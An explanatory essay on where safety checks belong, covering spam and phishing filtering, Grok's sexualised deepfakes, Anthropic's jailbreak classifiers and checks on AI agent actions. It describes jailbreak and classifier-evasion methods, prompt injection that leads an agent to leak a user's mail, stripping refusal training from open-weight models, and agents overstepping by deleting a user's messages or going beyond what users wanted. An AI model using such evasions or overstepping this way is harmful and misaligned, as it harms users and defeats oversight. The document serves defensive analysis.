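# Where to Place Safety Checks on Generated Content and AI Agent Actions

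## What a safety check does at each stage of a pipeline

A safety check is any step that inspects content, or an action that a program is about to take, and can block, hold, label or log it. Examples include a spam filter, the review queue at a social network, the training that leads a chatbot to decline a request for malware, and the pop-up that asks a user to approve a program's next command. These checks do similar work in different places, and people who design or regulate AI systems disagree about which place deserves most of the effort.

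Three stages cover most cases. At generation, a person or an AI model produces content or proposes an action. At distribution, intermediaries such as mail servers, platforms and app stores carry content to others. At the point of use, which some writers call consumption, content reaches a person or device, or an action reaches the system it changes.

Other reports divide the process differently. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) divides AI-written propaganda into four stages: building a model, getting access to it, spreading its output, and forming beliefs in an audience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) follows the developer's work from model development through deployment to later monitoring. The three-stage map follows the item being checked, which helps with emails and images that may never have involved an AI developer.

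The table shows who can check each of three example items and what information each checker has. The items are a phishing email that poses as an invoice, a fake intimate image of a real person, and an attempt by an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) to send a company file to an outside address.

| Item | Generation | Distribution | Point of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | The AI provider, if the writer used a model: sees the request | The mail provider: sees the finished message, the sender's history and similar mail to other people | The recipient, the employer and the device: know whether an invoice was due |
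| Fake intimate image | The operator of the image tool: sees the original photograph, the instruction and the result | The social network, host or search engine: sees the finished image, the account behind it and any complaints | The viewer and the viewer's device: see the image, rarely know whether the person consented |
| Agent sending a file | The model's provider: sees the conversation and the proposed action | Whoever runs the software between the model and real systems: sees the action, its target and the user's permissions | The company that runs the file store and mail account: knows how sensitive the file is and whose address it is |

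### A phishing email

Phishing uses scam messages to get people to open malicious links or attachments, or to hand over passwords or money. A check at generation can't catch a message that a scammer writes by hand. If the scammer asks a chatbot to write it, the chatbot may refuse, but the provider sees only a request for a persuasive note about an unpaid bill, which honest businesses also ask for.

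A mail server can check more signals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists the usual ones in *Phishing attacks*, its guidance for organisations: the sending machine's address, the domain name, the type of attachment, and the results of a malware scan. A domain's owner can also publish a policy instructing receiving servers to quarantine or reject mail that fails a test of origin. The server can then block a suspect message or file it in a junk folder. The NCSC warns that junk folders leave users with mail to manage and a chance of clicking on a bad link, while blocking everything suspicious loses some legitimate mail. Google states in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware before it reaches the user. That figure combines crude bulk spam with carefully written phishing, so it doesn't show how well the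 filter handles the hard cases.

The same NCSC guidance describes a real campaign in which a financial company with about 4,000 employees received 1,800 emails carrying malware, all disguised as an urgent invoice. A filtering service stopped 1,750 of them, about 97%. Of the 50 that reached inboxes, staff ignored or reported 36 and clicked on 14. In 13 of those 14 cases, the malware failed to launch because the devices were up to date. It installed itself once, and the company detected and blocked its attempt to contact its operator, then cleaned the machine within a few hours. The company first learned that emails had got past the filter when employees used a button to report them. The NCSC chose this case to illustrate layered defences, so the proportions may not be typical.

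### A fake intimate image

The operator of an image generator, such as a nudifier (a service that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image), can check both the user's instruction and the resulting image, while a message board checks only the post that a user uploads. *Moderation at the Crossroads*, a University of Chicago account of research on 14 generative AI tools, draws this contrast. Checking instructions can lead to many refusals. ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of US political campaigns before the 2024 election, according to *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025). This count doesn't show how many of those requests were harmful or how many other requests succeeded.

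Rescorla (2026) argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that operators of hosted tools could largely enforce a ban on all explicit images, because software can already recognise nudity. Allowing only images whose subjects consented is much harder, because nothing in a photograph shows whether its subject agreed. Operators can recognise celebrities and refuse to depict them, but this doesn't protect private individuals.

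A platform sees the image later, usually without the instruction that produced it. The platform can remove the image, and a search engine can drop it from results. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to set up a process for removing such images when a victim notifies them. The notice gives the platform information it can't get from the image alone, but only after the victim has found the image. At the point of use, software on a phone could blur the picture, which would spare the viewer but usually not the person pictured, who is somewhere else.

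### An agent sending a company file

An AI model cannot send a file by itself. Rescorla describes how it relies on the harness, the software around the model. The model receives the user's request and a list of available tools. When it needs a tool, it produces a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the tool. The harness recognises the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, often without notifying the user. The cycle repeats until the model can answer.

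The call to send the file may result from a badly phrased instruction, the model's own error, or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Rescorla gives the example of an email that causes an agent to leak the user's messages when the agent summarises it.

Suppose a company's AI agent tries to email a file to an outside address. The model's provider can train the model to decline, or run a classifier (a program that sorts items into allowed and not allowed) over the call. Either one may not have the information to tell whether the address belongs to the company's accountant or to a thief. The harness, the software that carries out the model's calls, can hold the call and ask the user for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does this by default before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto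 mode* reports that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, removes the need for many of those clicks, but someone has to configure it for each new capability. At the last stage, the company's own file store can deny the agent access to the file, and its mail account can refuse recipients outside an approved list.

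### Before the effect and after it

Blocking and holding stop an item before it takes effect. Logging leaves a record for someone to act on later, and a takedown removes a post after it has been published. How much harm a late check can still prevent depends on how the harm builds up.

A post does more damage as more people see it, so removing it after an hour still prevents further damage. A deletion or a payment does nearly all its damage at once. Rescorla mentions an AI agent that began deleting all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety. She could see from a complete log what she had lost, but she would need a backup to recover it. In another of Rescorla's cases, a Swiss businessman transferred several million francs after fraudsters cloned his business partner's voice. Recovering the money depends on banks and on how fast the thieves move it. The agent's email is like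 the payment, because the company doesn't control the mailbox that receives its file. Malware falls somewhere between. The company the NCSC describes caught its one infection in time because the program still had to contact its operator.

Intimate images only partly fit the pattern for posts. Removal limits their audience, but Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* points out that a fake can cross borders within minutes. The Knight essay also counts making the image as a harm in itself, before anyone shares it.

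Logs can also reveal activity that no single item shows. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media content, produce code for automating logins across platforms, and polish internal work reports. A moderator on X looking at a finished post would have seen none of that workflow. OpenAI also sees only part of such operations. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that these operators combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use several AI models at different points in their work.

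### Errors, bypasses and chokepoints

Every check lets some harmful items through and blocks some harmless ones. Suppose a mail server's phishing filter checks 10,000 emails, and 100 of them are phishing. The base rate, the share of items reaching a check that are harmful, is 1%. The filter catches 97 of the phishing emails and lets 3 through, so its miss rate, the share of harmful items it lets through, is 3%. It also blocks 99 of the 9,900 harmless emails, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it blocks, is 1%.

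Slightly more than half of the blocked emails (99 of 196) are harmless, even though both error rates look small. If only 10 of the 10,000 emails had been phishing, the same filter would have blocked about 100 harmless emails to catch about 10 phishing emails. An early check also lowers the base rate for later checks. After this filter, only 3 of the remaining 9,804 emails are phishing.

The two error rates can differ widely. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* repeats Anthropic's own figures for an automatic check on Claude Code's actions. The check's false positive rate on real traffic was 0.4%, so it seldom interrupts anyone, but it missed 17% of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

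A check may miss harmful content or actions by chance or because someone meant it to. A bypass is a route by which harmful content or actions avoid a check or pass it unnoticed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can sometimes get harmful output by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Other users move to a service that has no check. They have few such alternatives at a chokepoint, a stage that most harmful traffic must pass through and that few parties control. For example, a company's incoming mail server is a chokepoint for email attacks on its staff.

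Hosted AI services can look like one as well, since the most capable models run only on their makers' computers. Open-weight models weaken that control because their developers publish the numerical parameters, or weights. Anyone can then run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it after its release. Rescorla explains that a user who downloads one can leave out the filters that a hosted service would put around it, and can retrain it to undo its refusal training, which taught it to decline harmful requests.

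### Where the positions part

Advocates of checks at generation want to stop a model from producing harmful content at all because, as Just Security argues, moderators who act later must chase each new instance while the capability stays available. Advocates of checks in distribution want them at the mail servers and platforms that see finished items from many senders and can stop them before they reach many people. Advocates of checks at the point of use expect some harmful content and some misbehaving models to get through despite any upstream efforts, so they want to protect the people and systems on the receiving end.

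Few people apply just one of these views to every harm. Rescorla wants most defences against AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons to be in the physical world, such as controls on precursor materials, but would focus defences against fake intimate images on mainstream AI services and social platforms.

Much of the disagreement is about who has the information to judge. The provider of a model may know what the user asked for, the mail server has a record of what else the sender has sent, and the accounts department knows whether it ordered anything. People also disagree about who is harmed by errors. An overcautious model turns away users with legitimate requests, while an overcautious mail filter withholds messages that the recipient may never know existed. Critics of controls on models argue that these controls hamper useful applications and prevent little harm, and the Knight essay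 largely agrees.

The positions also differ in how easily people can avoid a check and whether it depends on the model's maker. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, reads European law as tying duties to control. On this reading, the Act relaxes some of a developer's obligations once the developer releases the weights freely, and shifts the burden to whoever deploys the model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways of governing AI models in use and reaches a compatible technical result: retraining a model removes the controls inside it, while controls that a platform applies from outside can persist.

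## The case for checking at generation

Advocates of checks at generation argue that once a fake intimate image is online, every repost and download needs its own removal, and that none of those copies would exist if the image tool had refused the first request. The tool's operator also sees the user's instruction. A refusal comes before anyone is hurt, while a removal rule leaves the image up until someone finds it, complains and waits for an answer.

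The wait for harmful content to be removed can be long. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found live manipulated sexual images of eight of them, all women. They partly blame EU rules that apply only after the harm is done and rely on victims to find and report the images. The United States and Britain now require removal within 48 hours, which is faster but still gives other people up to two days to save a copy.

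### How providers guard a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can put checks inside the model and on both sides of it.

The first safeguard is refusal training, and some developers also filter dangerous material out of the training data. Users can often get past refusal training with a jailbreak, a prompt worded or arranged to bypass it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes tests in which jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with no other safeguard.

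The next safeguard is a classifier that can block a request before the model answers. Another classifier scores the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a separate program for each. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. The team generated artificial training examples from these rules, so they can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and retraining the classifiers.

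The last safeguard applies to accounts. A provider can suspend a user who keeps trying, report that user to the police, or restrict a risky feature to customers who have given payment details. These measures take some diligence. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, reports AI-made child abuse images to the US clearinghouse for such tips. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the clearinghouse found more than 90% of xAI's reports useless because they lacked key information.

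### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest with cash rewards, outsiders found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a subject.

Later testing showed that attackers could exploit the design because one classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer. They could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or get an answer that made sense only to someone who had read the request. These disguises also made the model less capable. On a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another. An attacker who gets through may therefore get a poor answer,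 but the difference between the two disguises suggests that people could find others that reduce accuracy less.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fixed the weakness by having one classifier assess the answer together with the request. This classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so the team looked for a way to screen out ordinary traffic first with little compute.

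The team settled on a linear probe. A language model computes a large set of internal numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. The probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds them up, which gives a running score for how harmful the exchange looks. Because the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the team averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't halt an answer. They also adjusted the training so that the probe could rate a harmless opening as harmless even when the rest of the answer was dangerous.

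If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier instead of refusing it. The final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. About 5.5% of traffic went to this second stage.

To test each version, the team recruited people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team counted a bypass as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

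| Version | Attempts by testers | High-risk bypasses found | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost of the classifiers (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one second | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

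The fall in cost is the clearest result. Anthropic estimates that the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. At the third version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced one or two high-risk bypasses, so finding only one doesn't show an improvement over that version. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. But testers hadn't found one for the third version either, and experts outside the reward programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

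The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% reduction, from 0.38% in the original study to 0.05%, but the reduction is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the older design. The 0.05% is a share of all traffic in a month-long trial, so it includes any refusals that were warranted.

Even with those caveats, a provider can now guard a text model against requests for weapons information at very little cost. But the classifiers cover only that subject, and a provider has to choose to install them.

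### Grok on X

Grok belongs to the same corporate group as the social network X. People could use it through its own website and app, through a chat window inside X, or by tagging the @Grok account in a public thread, where everyone could see its reply. The fullest official account of what followed is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). It records that @Grok became able to make images in March 2025 and to edit them about a month later. In July, xAI switched to a model that better preserved a real person's face. On 23 and 24 December, the companies added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted.

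Within days, users were using Grok to undress women and children in photographs. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that @Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. An AI model sorted them, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That 2% includes fully clothed people, but Bouchaud reviewed the group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, a few of them very young children.

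The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated the total from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days from 29 December, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample were sexualised and 101 of those probably showed children. Scaled up, that comes to about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. A separate, more conservative count in The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women among 4.4 million that Grok posted in nine days.

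None of these figures is a count of images made without consent, and SpaceDaily notes that CCDH didn't attempt one. Bouchaud's data gives a hint, since about 95% of the posts that tagged @Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging it hadn't written the original post. But these percentages cover every use of @Grok, including ordinary questions.

xAI told the Canadian investigators that it filtered Grok's requests and outputs, checked for words such as "child", and used lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Such lists can't match a newly generated image. xAI's own privacy assessment had rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk. The companies blamed "adversarial users" who disguised their requests with innocent-sounding words. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) disputes this, arguing that simple, direct requests were enough.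 Bouchaud's sample supports AI Forensics, since words for swimwear and for removing clothing were among the most common in the requests.

X started its crisis protocol on 28 December. On 8 January, xAI blocked @Grok from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. Nearly all of the 3 million images estimated by CCDH were made between those dates, when the companies already knew about the problem. On 14 January, X announced that @Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for any user. X said it was also blocking users from generating such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

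The changes had an effect on the @Grok account, where AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. It is less clear how far the fix extended beyond that account. xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it applied the same measures to Grok's own app and website on 14 January, but AI Forensics reported that people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals on 20 January. In March, X said that violations by Grok had fallen by about half, but the Canadian office replied that it couldn't tell what total had halved. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the problem persisted months later.

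Regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The case was still open, with no provisional decision, when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October. Ofcom has narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, setting aside the duties specific to children after X closed a gap in its age checks that had little to do with the Grok reports. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and has promised another update this year.

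The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the Commission was still undecided on 3 December, the week an EU ban on nudifiers took effect, and that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. In Canada, the privacy commissioner concluded in June that both companies had broken the law and recommended suspending the image tool. The companies refused to suspend it but agreed to outside audits and regular monitoring. The commissioner can't force them to comply, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026). In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI.

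### When the platform makes the content

Just Security uses the Grok case to argue that removal rules no longer fit. Platform law was based on a division of labour in which users made the content and platforms carried it. Content rules told platforms what to remove, label or show to fewer people, while capability rules, such as limits on training data or required safety features, covered what a system could do. @Grok broke down this division because it both made pictures from a user's line of text and published them. Removing a picture and punishing the user leaves the service able to make more. Just Security concludes that regulators should treat the ability to produce such images on demand as a violation in its own right.

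It is hard to see how removing images after complaints could have kept up with Grok. CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised images works out at 190 a minute. At that rate, Grok would have made more than half a million before a 48-hour deadline for removing the first one had passed. X told the Canadian investigators that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts in response to reports from users in Canada. That figure isn't directly comparable with CCDH's, because nobody knows how many of the 3 million images involved Canadians and X also ran its own sweeps.

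Just Security also criticises X's country-by-country block. The person harmed is the one in the picture, who may live far from the user who requested it. Blocking British users from making such images does little to protect a woman in Britain if someone abroad can still make one of her. Just Security therefore wants X to apply its restrictions worldwide.

The old division also leaves a gap in British law. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other on X, but generally not an image that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web. If that image is pornographic, the service must check the user's age, but Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. So the same company could produce the same picture under different rules, depending on where the user typed the request.

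X and xAI respond that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The Canadian office rejected this because the companies built the tool, host it and offer it as part of a business. Just Security reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design even though a customer did the damage. I find this reasoning persuasive for @Grok, where direct requests were enough and one corporate group controlled both the model and the platform. It is weaker when someone makes an image with one company's tool and uploads it to another company's site, because the second company has no control over the tool.

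Just Security also calls for regulation "at the model level", although most of the fixes that X and xAI described were changes to the service around the model, such as better filters and a paywall. These are still checks at generation, but they depend on the operator keeping control of the service, which fits the view that safety isn't a property of a model on its own.

### Ambiguous requests and other providers

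A check at generation works best when the request or the output shows that something is wrong. Often neither does, as with the scammer's invoice email. A student may ask the same chemistry question as someone with worse intentions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. An average refusal rate of 0.05% can hide this problem, because most chatbot users never ask about chemistry, and a working chemist could be refused far more often than the average user.

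With pictures, the missing fact is whether the person shown consented. The Canadian office accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a service like X, but didn't accept this as an excuse from companies that had created the difficulty themselves. An operator that can't check consent can refuse the whole category, as X eventually did for @Grok's edits of real people. This also blocks some harmless edits, but that seems a small loss in this case.

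Advocates of checks at generation reply that some outputs are unlawful whatever the context. In Britain, nobody may possess an intimate image of a person under 18, even an artificial one. A provider therefore only has to judge whether the person depicted looks like a child, not why the user wants the image, and it can refuse doubtful cases. Just Security adds that regulators could act quickly on Grok because nobody needed convincing that these images were harmful.

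The reply is less complete for adults, because the question of consent comes up again. British law prohibits sharing an intimate image without the person's consent and, since 6 February 2026, creating or requesting one without it.

Just Security would extend similar scrutiny to models that can write malware, imitate specific people or produce targeted disinformation. It considers the lawful uses of these abilities a poor defence when the harm is severe and foreseeable and proportionate controls could reduce it. That test is reasonable, but it requires someone to weigh the harm against the burden of the controls, which was unnecessary for images of children.

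The other main objection is that a provider's check binds only the people who use that provider. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh argues that the problem of AI-made sexual images on X goes well beyond Grok. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm to the politicians they studied occurs on small, often offshore sites, and they want the EU's nudifier ban to also cover the misuse of open-weight models.

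The Grok figures suggest that convenience matters too. Nudifiers existed before December 2025, but millions of these images appeared within days of X putting an editing button on people's pictures. Many of the users may never have looked for a specialist site. AI Forensics found that verified accounts made 22% of @Grok's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards, so the paywall stopped most of the earlier users from making images through that account. None of these studies tracked how many of those users gave up and how many moved to another tool, including Grok's own website.

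## How email came to be checked in transit

A chatbot's refusal stops only the people who use that chatbot, and email had the same problem long before chatbots existed. Engineers couldn't check mail where people wrote it, so they tried checking it at the sender's internet connection, on the reader's own computer and on the mail server that receives the message. All three are still used, but most checking now happens on the receiving server. Others targeted spammers' income through the banks that served them.

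### Blocking mail at the sender's end

Mail servers pass messages to each other over a channel called port 25. A home computer infected with malware can use the same channel to send spam directly to recipients' mail servers, so many internet providers block port 25 on home connections. To send email, their customers must log in to a mail service and send through its servers, where the operator can limit the number of messages and suspend accounts that send spam.

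The block works only on networks whose owners apply it, and it does not stop spam from rented servers or stolen accounts. The internet provider has to deal with customers who want to run their own mail servers, while most of the spam it stops was headed for other companies' users. One benefit to the provider is that other mail servers keep accepting mail from its addresses, so even this control on the sending side depends partly on pressure from receiving servers.

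### Filters trained on one person's mail

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham argued that spammers can get around any other barrier but still have to deliver their message, so he wanted software that recognised the message itself. He first spent six months writing rules by hand. Searching for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam was much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. He then tried a program that learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones.

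The program counts how often each word appears in the two collections. Suppose a word appears 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail. Graham doubled the legitimate count to make the filter less likely to block legitimate mail, so the 10 becomes 20 and the word's spam probability is 200 ÷ 220, or about 0.91. Without the doubling, it would be about 0.95.

When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them. In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" had 0.99. If a message contained only those two clues, the calculation would be:

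- Evidence for spam: 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.9603
- Evidence against spam: 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003
- Combined probability: 0.9603 ÷ (0.9603 + 0.0003) = 0.9997, or 99.97%

Innocent words lower the combined spam probability. One of Graham's examples contained "madam" and "promotion", each with a spam probability of 0.99, but also "shortest" and "mandatory", each at about 0.05. The fifteen words used in the calculation gave a combined probability of 0.9027, just above his cut-off of 0.9. The formula treats each word as separate evidence, although words like "sex" and "sexy" tend to appear together, so it can overstate the certainty of the result.

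On his own mail, Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. He thought training on one person's mail was a strength, because a spammer couldn't easily write one message that would pass everybody's filter. The name of the programming language Lisp, for example, appeared in many of his legitimate emails and none of his spam, so it worked almost like a password.

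Graham built his filter into a web-based mail reader, and other programmers brought the method to people's own computers. Graham's *Plan for Spam FAQ* lists nine such filters for Microsoft's Outlook. Most commercial server filters still used hand-written rules at the time. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* reports that a similar program reached 95% accuracy within a day of being installed and nearly 99% after two months.

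Those two months point to a weakness in personal filters. Each person had to install one and keep correcting it, and it learned from only one mailbox. A mail provider can learn about a new scam from the first few people who report it and then protect everyone else. Graham had proposed a "delete-as-spam" button to train each user's filter, and large providers kept the button but pooled their users' reports.

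Graham also hoped that good filters would make spam unprofitable, so that spammers would stop sending it. But they kept sending it, and more than twenty years later Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023).

### One message through a modern server

Suppose a scammer sends a Gmail user a fake invoice with a real supplier's address in the "From" line. Providers differ in the order of their checks, but a typical server starts with the connection. It can look up whether the sending machine's numerical address has sent spam before. Gmail can also reject mail from a machine whose name and address records don't match. A history of spam is useful evidence, but a new machine has no history to check.

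The server next uses the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) to check the sending machine against a list published by the owner of the domain in the return address. The machine gives this address during delivery, and readers don't normally see it, so a message can pass SPF for one domain while its "From" line shows another. If a message fails SPF, some servers reject it before they receive any of its text. This saves work, but it can lose a legitimate message that would have passed a later check.

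With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs the message with a private key, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key that the signing domain's owner has published. A valid signature shows that a server with the private key signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. Again, the signing domain may differ from the one in the "From" line.

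Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) closes that gap. A message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the "From" line. The domain's owner can require an exact match or accept any domain under the same organisation, such as billing.supplier.example for supplier.example. *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026) records that DMARC became an internet standards-track protocol on 20 May 2026. Large mail systems had already used it for more than ten years.

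| Check | What a pass shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The domain in the return address allows this machine to send its mail | Whether the reader sees the same domain in the "From" line |
| DKIM | A server with the signing domain's private key signed the message | Whether the reader sees the same domain in the "From" line |
| DMARC | The owner of the domain in the "From" line authorised its use | Whether the sender is honest, or whether the domain merely resembles a familiar one |

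The fake invoice fails DMARC because the scammer's machine isn't on the supplier's list and can't produce the supplier's signature. But an invoice from a similar-looking domain that the scammer owns could pass all three checks. An invoice that shows the supplier's name beside an unrelated address could also pass, since DMARC doesn't examine the display name. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) warns that a pass by itself doesn't mean a message is safe or wanted. A pass lets the receiving server link the message to a domain and judge it by that domain's track record.

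The server also scores an email's content, including its words, links and attachments. Google added a language model trained on spam, phishing and malware that by itself blocks 20% more spam than before (Wen, 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*). In a test by outside researchers, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives. That test is too small to predict performance at a large provider. Even if all 381 emails had been harmless, a model that wrongly flags nearly 0.8% of harmless emails could still have flagged none of them.

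Finally, the server rejects the message, puts it in the spam folder or delivers it to the inbox. Under DMARC, a domain's owner can publish a policy for mail that fails the checks, but the receiver decides whether to follow it. If the server rejects the message during the connection, the sending server can tell its user that delivery failed. Some servers instead accept a message and then discard it, so an honest sender doesn't find out that it was lost. Explaining a rejection helps an honest sender fix a fault, but it may also help an attacker.

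Receivers can also send domain owners regular reports on mail that uses their domains. These reports expose impostors, but Herr and Levine suggest that they may matter more for helping owners find gaps in their own setup, such as a billing system that nobody configured to sign its mail.

### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

For years, SPF and DKIM were optional. *Landing another blow against email phishing* (Dawes, 2012) described forged "From" addresses as a common phishing technique that Google and other companies were working together to stop. By the end of 2013, 91.4% of the non-spam mail reaching Gmail came from senders that used SPF or DKIM, according to *Google says it's getting the better of spam and phishing mails* (Khedekar, 2013). If Gmail had rejected all mail without authentication, it would have lost the remaining 9% or so, which was still a lot of legitimate mail.

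Google and Yahoo used their position as receivers to make senders fix this. In October 2023, they announced that from February 2024 bulk senders would have to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click, and keep spam complaints low. Kumaran explained that many bulk senders had badly configured systems, which let attackers hide among them.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, counting all the subdomains of a main domain together. A sender who reaches that number once keeps the status permanently. Bulk senders must set up both SPF and DKIM, and at least one of them must match the "From" domain. They should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. At 5,000 messages a day, those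 limits are about 5 and 15 complaints. Yahoo hasn't tied its rules to a fixed number. According to the email company Mailgun, Yahoo product director Marcel Becker told senders that anyone who regularly sends mass mail should assume the rules apply.

Google introduced the penalties in stages. Senders first received temporary errors on a small portion of their non-compliant mail, and Google began rejecting some of it in April 2024, according to TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*. Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with both temporary and permanent rejections, according to a notice to senders that is still in its FAQ.

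As of 2026, the penalty depends on the rule. Mail that lacks SPF or DKIM, or whose "From" line doesn't match either, can bounce or go to the spam folder. A sender with a complaint rate above 0.3% loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate stays below that level for seven days in a row. High complaint rates also make Gmail less likely to deliver the sender's mail to the inbox. The rules don't cover mail to the business accounts that Google hosts.

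In 2022, before these rules, Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses, and Kumaran credits that requirement with a 75% drop in the unauthenticated messages that users received. The available figures for the 2024 rules come from Google by way of Forbes and Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, reports a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages, with 265 billion fewer in 2024. If both numbers cover the same period, more than 140 billion such messages still arrived.

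Neither percentage measures how much fraud the rules prevented. Some of the drop must come from honest companies that configured their systems, and spammers can authenticate domains too. The DMARC requirement is also weak, because Google lets senders ask receivers to take no action when a message fails. Valimail found that most email marketers did so. Still, authentication helps receivers connect complaints to a domain and treat the remaining unauthenticated mail with suspicion.

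### Machine-written spam

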